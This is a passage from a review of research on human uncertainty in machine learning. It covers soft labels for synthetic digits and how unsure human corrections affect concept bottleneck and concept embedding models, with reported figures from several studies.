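Later studies have collected new judgments instead of reusing H-Mix. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio come closest to supplying the missing control. They had people relabel synthetic handwritten digits from earlier research, which had used one neural network to blend pairs of digits and another to give the results soft labels. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The majority answer differed from the second network's top class for about 33 percent of the synthetic digits, compared with about 3 percent for real digits from MNIST. The team deliberately included many hard images, so neither figure is an error rate for the full dataset.

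Pavlovic and colleagues then separated the effect of correcting the top class from the effect of using soft labels. On synthetic digits that people disagreed about, replacing the network's soft labels with the human majority vote raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing the majority vote with human soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3 points. In one model, the gap between predictions and human answers (zero means identical) fell from 1.61 with the network's soft labels to 0.91 with majority votes and 0.48 with human soft labels.

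Inaccurate soft labels did worse than human hard labels, so softness alone is not enough. But the study does not include ordinary label smoothing, so it answers only part of the objection to the H-Mix result. It also gives little reason to collect finely graded confidence. Counting "unsure" as half a "yes" gave nearly the same results as counting it as a full "yes", which suggests that the labels are useful mainly because they show which classes people consider possible. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that results from digits and small models may not hold for natural images.

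H-Mix also leaves open whether individual departures from the midpoint are differences in perception or just noise. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that some of these differences are stable. They generated about 20,000 images of digits that lie between two classes, such as 3 and 7, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. Fine-tuning a network on the pooled answers raised the correlation between its uncertainty and human disagreement from 0.08 to 0.74. Fine-tuning it further on one person's answers made its predictions of that person's choices about 5 percentage points more accurate, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people. Pure noise would not be predictable in this way, although a habit of favoring certain digits might be.

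People also saw digits the researchers had not intended. For about a fifth of the images, more than 20 percent of answers named neither target digit. A similar study of facial expressions, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), collected 22,450 answers from 66 people on 1,678 synthetic faces.

People can label only a small fraction of the synthetic images that a training run might use. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) also reports that the mixing coefficient is an inaccurate label, in this case for blends made with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It proposes relabeling the blends with another neural network. This costs far less than asking people, but the labels that Pavlovic and colleagues found wrong about a third of the time also came from a neural network.

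## What happens when the person correcting a model is unsure?

The labels discussed so far shape a model before anyone uses it, but people can also correct a model while it is running. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people are unsure of their corrections.

The study uses concept-based models, which work in two steps. The model first estimates features that people can name, called concepts, such as whether a bird has a striped chest. It then predicts the class, such as the species, from those estimates. If g turns an image x into concepts and f turns concepts into a class, the prediction is

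ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

In an intervention, a person replaces one of the estimated concepts with their own value, and the program runs f again to update the prediction. Suppose a model tells two sparrow species apart by chest stripes alone. It estimates the probability of stripes, c, computes a score s = 4c − 2, and converts s into a probability for the striped species, 1/(1 + e^−s). If the model misses the stripes and sets c to 0.1, it gives the striped species a probability of 17 percent. Someone who sees the stripes sets c to 1, which raises this to 88 percent. Someone who is only 70 percent sure can enter 0.7, which gives 69 percent.

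Earlier experiments usually simulated the person by copying the concept values recorded in the dataset, which assumes that people are always right and certain. Collins and colleagues dropped the assumption of certainty for two kinds of model. A concept bottleneck model predicts the class from the concept values alone. A concept embedding model also attaches a list of learned numbers to each concept, which can carry information that the named concepts leave out.

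### Simulated doubt

For a controlled test, the team built UMNIST from the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each example has ten images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The concepts record which images are 1s, and the task is to count the 1s. A setting δ, between 0 and 1, controls how uncertain the concept values are. For a 0, the program draws the concept value at random between 0 and δ, and for a 1, between 1 − δ and 1. It then blends the image with a digit of the other kind in the same proportion, much as mixup does. With δ at 0.4, for example, a 1 might get the value 0.8 and an image that is 80 percent 1 and 20 percent 0, but it still counts as a 1 in the correct answer.

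Models trained on labels without uncertainty gained much less from uncertain interventions than from certain ones, especially concept embedding models at δ = 0.6. After interventions on half of the concepts, models trained with some uncertainty (δ = 0.2 or 0.4) performed better at test values of δ = 0.4 and 0.6 than models trained without it, but too much uncertainty in training made the results worse.

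The construction of UMNIST suggests one reason for this pattern. Up to δ = 0.5, every concept value stays on the correct side of 0.5. At δ = 0.6, one value in six falls on the wrong side, and only about 16 percent of examples have all ten values on the correct side. High settings of δ therefore introduce errors as well as uncertainty. The simulated person also reports the blending proportion exactly, which real people often failed to do in the mixup study.

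Results were mixed on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the models had to predict the label "No Finding" from 13 other findings, such as lung lesions. Simulated doubt again made interventions less useful. The dataset also has real "uncertain" marks, and giving these a value above zero during interventions improved the predictions. This makes sense because a possible lesion is some evidence against "No Finding", and entering it as zero discards that evidence. Using the marks in training had little effect, partly because they make up only 5 percent of the annotations. The marks are also an imperfect record of human doubt, since some may reflect problems in extracting the labels.

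### What does "probably" mean?

CUB, the standard dataset for concept-based models, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its annotators described each bird in 28 groups of concepts, such as wing color and beak shape, and marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use "probably" in an intervention, a researcher has to turn it into a number and decide which options the doubt applies to.

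Suppose an annotator says a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped, and the researcher reads this as a probability of 0.7. Collins and colleagues distinguish broad uncertainty, which applies to every option, from narrow uncertainty, which applies to only a few.

| Beak shape | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dagger | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pointed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rounded | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hooked | 0.3 | 0 |

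The broad reading treats each shape as a separate yes-or-no question and gives each rejected shape the remaining 0.3. The values then add up to 1.6, or 3.4 with ten shapes. The narrow reading is more realistic for someone who is torn between two shapes, but we can't tell from the word "probably" which two. The broad reading could make interventions much less effective, and so could the choice of number.

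Interventions worked much better when the team used labels averaged over all the photos of a species instead of one annotator's labels for one photo. Collins and colleagues treat this as a difference between group and individual uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that a full set of species-level labels gives away the answer. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual species-level labels are the same for every photo of a species and different for each species. In Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, replacing every concept with its species-level label raised accuracy from 74.3 to 99.8 percent. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers only on what annotators had recorded for each photo, the best one reached 37.5 percent accuracy. Simulated interventions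 on CUB can therefore greatly overstate how much people could help by describing what they see.

### Asking for detailed answers

To avoid guessing what people meant, Collins and colleagues built UElic, an interface in which people select the options they find plausible and drag bars to show how likely each one is. They recruited 89 people online, each of whom labeled all 28 concept groups for two bird photos. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 annotations.

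Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, although the many features that were easy to rate at 0, such as purple feathers, improved their scores. A few were very poorly calibrated. Features that people rated as unlikely were present more often than they said, and features they rated as very likely were present less often. Collins and colleagues suggest that people saved effort by leaving out plausible options and rounding high probabilities up to 100. The answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. The peak at 50 is probably due largely to the interface, which started each bar there.

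The team then used these answers as interventions on concept embedding models. Some answers corrected a wrong prediction, and others made a right prediction wrong. Some harm remained even with an idealized selection rule that had access to the true species and every human answer in advance. At each step, the rule picked the answer that most raised the probability of the correct species. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last answers lowered it. Training on CUB's coarser uncertainty marks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

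In the study, the researchers collected people's answers first and replayed them to the models later, so participants never saw a model's estimates or decided which ones to correct. The University of Cambridge's news article about the study, *How sure is sure?*, is therefore misleading when it says that performance "degraded rapidly when machines were replaced with humans", because nobody replaced a machine or used one. The participants were crowd workers, whereas the paper's motivating example is a doctor. The models had repeatedly misclassified about half of the photos, and these may be unusually hard for people too.

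The experiment also cannot separate doubt from error. The paper lacks a useful control, which would be to round the same people's answers to yes or no and use those as interventions. If the rounded answers did more harm, it would be better to let people express doubt, even if their probabilities were poor.

### Whose answer is right?

The calibration results depend on what counts as correct, which in CUB-S is based on averages over all the birds of a species. Someone can be unsure and still well calibrated, for example by giving two tail shapes 50 percent each when one of them is right. But if the tail is hidden and someone therefore gives every shape a low probability, the species average can make this honest answer count as an error. A correct description of a bird that looks unlike most of its species can also count as an error.

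Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the averages are not definitive. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues found that the usual species-level labels, which use majority votes, agree with the annotations of individual photos on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations marked "definitely" raises this to about 84 percent, so careless or hesitant annotators are not the main cause. The photo-level annotations are also unreliable, because each photo had a single annotator and some annotators described body parts that are not visible. The poor calibration in CUB-S is therefore partly due to the labels used as the reference, though Collins and colleagues also found genuine mistakes when they checked by hand.

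A correct answer can also cause problems if the model's estimate reflects something other than the concept it is labeled with. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each concept describes and measured how the model's estimate changed. In a concept embedding model, the estimate fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random region. An estimate labeled "curved beak" may depend mostly on signs of the species elsewhere in the image. If so, the second step of the model has learned to use that estimate as evidence about the whole bird, and someone who changes it after looking at the beak may get an unexpected result. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions directly, but this mismatch could explain some of the harm that CUB-S answers did even when people were right.

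### Live corrections

Later studies have let people intervene on a running model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 clinicians with dermatology training diagnose ten skin images each with the help of a concept bottleneck model. The clinicians' interventions generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the model's concepts, but mostly did not improve its diagnoses. Clinicians who intervened were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who did not. In a companion study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Interventions raised the model's accuracy only when the researchers had deliberately given people a weaker model.

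These small studies support the 2023 finding that human input does not reliably improve a model. Participants set concepts with a slider, and someone who chose 0.6 might have been expressing doubt or just testing how the model reacts. Replayed answers cannot show this problem. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the clinicians' 93 interventions as exploration, meaning that they had chosen a middling value or changed the same concept repeatedly.

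*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger studies, with 705 participants. In one, people had to tell two sparrow species apart with help from a model that was right on 80 percent of the photos. The researchers chose photos in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand, which removes the problem of hidden tails. They randomly assigned people to different kinds of help.

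| Help from the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Predicted species | 79% |
| Predicted species and concepts | 82% |
| Predicted species and concepts, with interventions | 83% |

Participants who could intervene were right on 88 percent of the photos where they did so and on 79 percent of the others. Intervening may not explain the whole gap, because people chose when to do it, and the most motivated may have done it most. The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison, in which the ability to intervene added only one point. About a third of those who could intervene never did.

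In the other study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure". Accuracy was 82 percent with interventions and 83 percent without. In both tasks, people changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, but the gap was larger in the bird task (33 percent of wrong concepts and 5 percent of right ones) than in the email task (22 and 9 percent). Clear concepts therefore seem to make corrections more accurate. In both studies, people could only switch a concept on or off, so they couldn't express doubt about it.

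### Wrong labels in training

The finding that moderate uncertainty in training helps does not extend to wrong labels. Park and colleagues flipped concept labels at random before training concept bottleneck models on CUB. Flipping 10 percent of labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, and flipping 40 percent lowered it from 74.3 to 4.0 percent. Even perfect interventions on every concept raised that 4.0 percent to only 53.1 percent. Models trained on clean labels tolerated a few wrong interventions, but models trained on flipped labels lost considerably more accuracy from them. These results fit the explanation suggested above for UMNIST, since a value of 0.7 for a feature that is present still indicates that it is probably there, while a flipped label marks it as definitely absent.

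Park and colleagues found that about 23 percent of the concepts accounted for most of the damage, and that the model tended to be unsure about these concepts. With 20 percent of labels flipped, ten perfect interventions on the concepts with the most uncertain estimates raised accuracy from 50.3 to 82.0 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for randomly chosen concepts. Choosing concepts this way may work less well with real people, because the person may be unsure about the same concepts as the model. If a tail is hidden, for example, both will be unsure, and Collins and colleagues warn that asking about such a concept is not ideal.

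*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes how models learn from labels that may be wrong. Its method assumes only that the recorded label is better than the model's prediction. If the model gives that label a probability of p, the usual training signal is proportional to 1 − p, and the new one to (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, this halves the update. At p = 0.1, it only reduces the signal from 0.9 to 0.81, so a clearly wrong label that the model finds improbable still has nearly its full effect.

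The team also tested errors that were more common where annotators were less sure, flipping 10 percent of the CUB labels that annotators were most confident about and progressively more of the others. With these errors, their method raised the accuracy of concept bottleneck models from 73.3 to 79.3 percent and that of concept embedding models from 70.4 to 75.7 percent. But it also raised the bottleneck models from 75.3 to 80.0 percent without added errors, so most of their gain is not specific to doubtful labels. The embedding models gained only 0.7 points without added errors, which is better evidence that the method protects against such errors. The method does not address doubt during an intervention.

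### Which corrections should count?

An intervention replaces the model's estimate with the person's, even if the person is less sure. Suppose the model gives a 95 percent probability that the chest in a photo is striped, and a person looking at the photo gives 60 percent. Both estimates favor stripes, but the intervention lowers the probability from 95 to 60 percent. If the two judgments were independent and well calibrated, and stripes were as likely as not beforehand, the right way to combine them would be to multiply their odds. Multiplying 19 to 1 by 1.5 to 1 gives 28.5 to 1, or about 97 percent.

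In practice, the two judgments are not independent because they come from the same photo, and people's probabilities are often inaccurate. Such miscalibration is a problem for human oversight in general. If someone rounds 90 percent up to 100, the model can't correct them when they are wrong. Collins and colleagues suggest adjusting each person's probabilities according to their past accuracy, or training people to judge their confidence better. Both require cases with known answers, and CUB-S has two photos per person, which is too few to show whether such adjustments would work.

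In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) show how much less interventions can help when the person making them is fallible. They generated images of two types of fictional robot, which differ in features such as foot shape and whether they have knees. They simulated an expert who was right 80 percent of the time on every concept. The table shows the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model, which was 84.5 percent without interventions.

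| Source of corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

With the fallible expert, one correction was better than seven. The expert was right about 80 percent of the time, so if its errors are independent, all seven answers are right for only 21 percent of robots, and each extra answer could overwrite a correct estimate. The language model was about as accurate, but its errors were mostly about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the gains swapped too. A person's average accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict whether their corrections will help. This confirms, under controlled conditions, the mix of helpful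 and harmful answers in CUB-S, though the simulated expert could not express doubt.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes training a selector to choose between the model's prediction and the answer of a person who may be wrong. This drops the assumption that a human answer is always better, but it does not combine the two answers.

### Passing on doubt in words

Language models can use a word like "probably" without turning it into a number. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave three language models, none trained for the task, the features that CUB annotators had recorded and asked the models to identify the bird from seven to nine species. Adding the annotators' words "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" raised macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every species equally, by 2.0 to 7.8 percentage points. For two models that were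 also given the photo, the change ranged from a negligible loss to a gain of 2.1 points.

This is the most direct answer so far to the ambiguity that Collins and colleagues found, although choosing among nine species is much easier than choosing among 200. In a control that would have been useful for H-Mix, Chatterjee and colleagues took photos of places such as parks and supermarkets and shuffled the confidence scores among the features. The models did 14 to 20 points better with correctly matched scores than with shuffled ones, so they were using the link between each feature and its score. But those scores came from another AI model, and the team did not repeat the test with the bird annotators' words. The annotators' certainty also did little or nothing to predict whether a model would name the right species.
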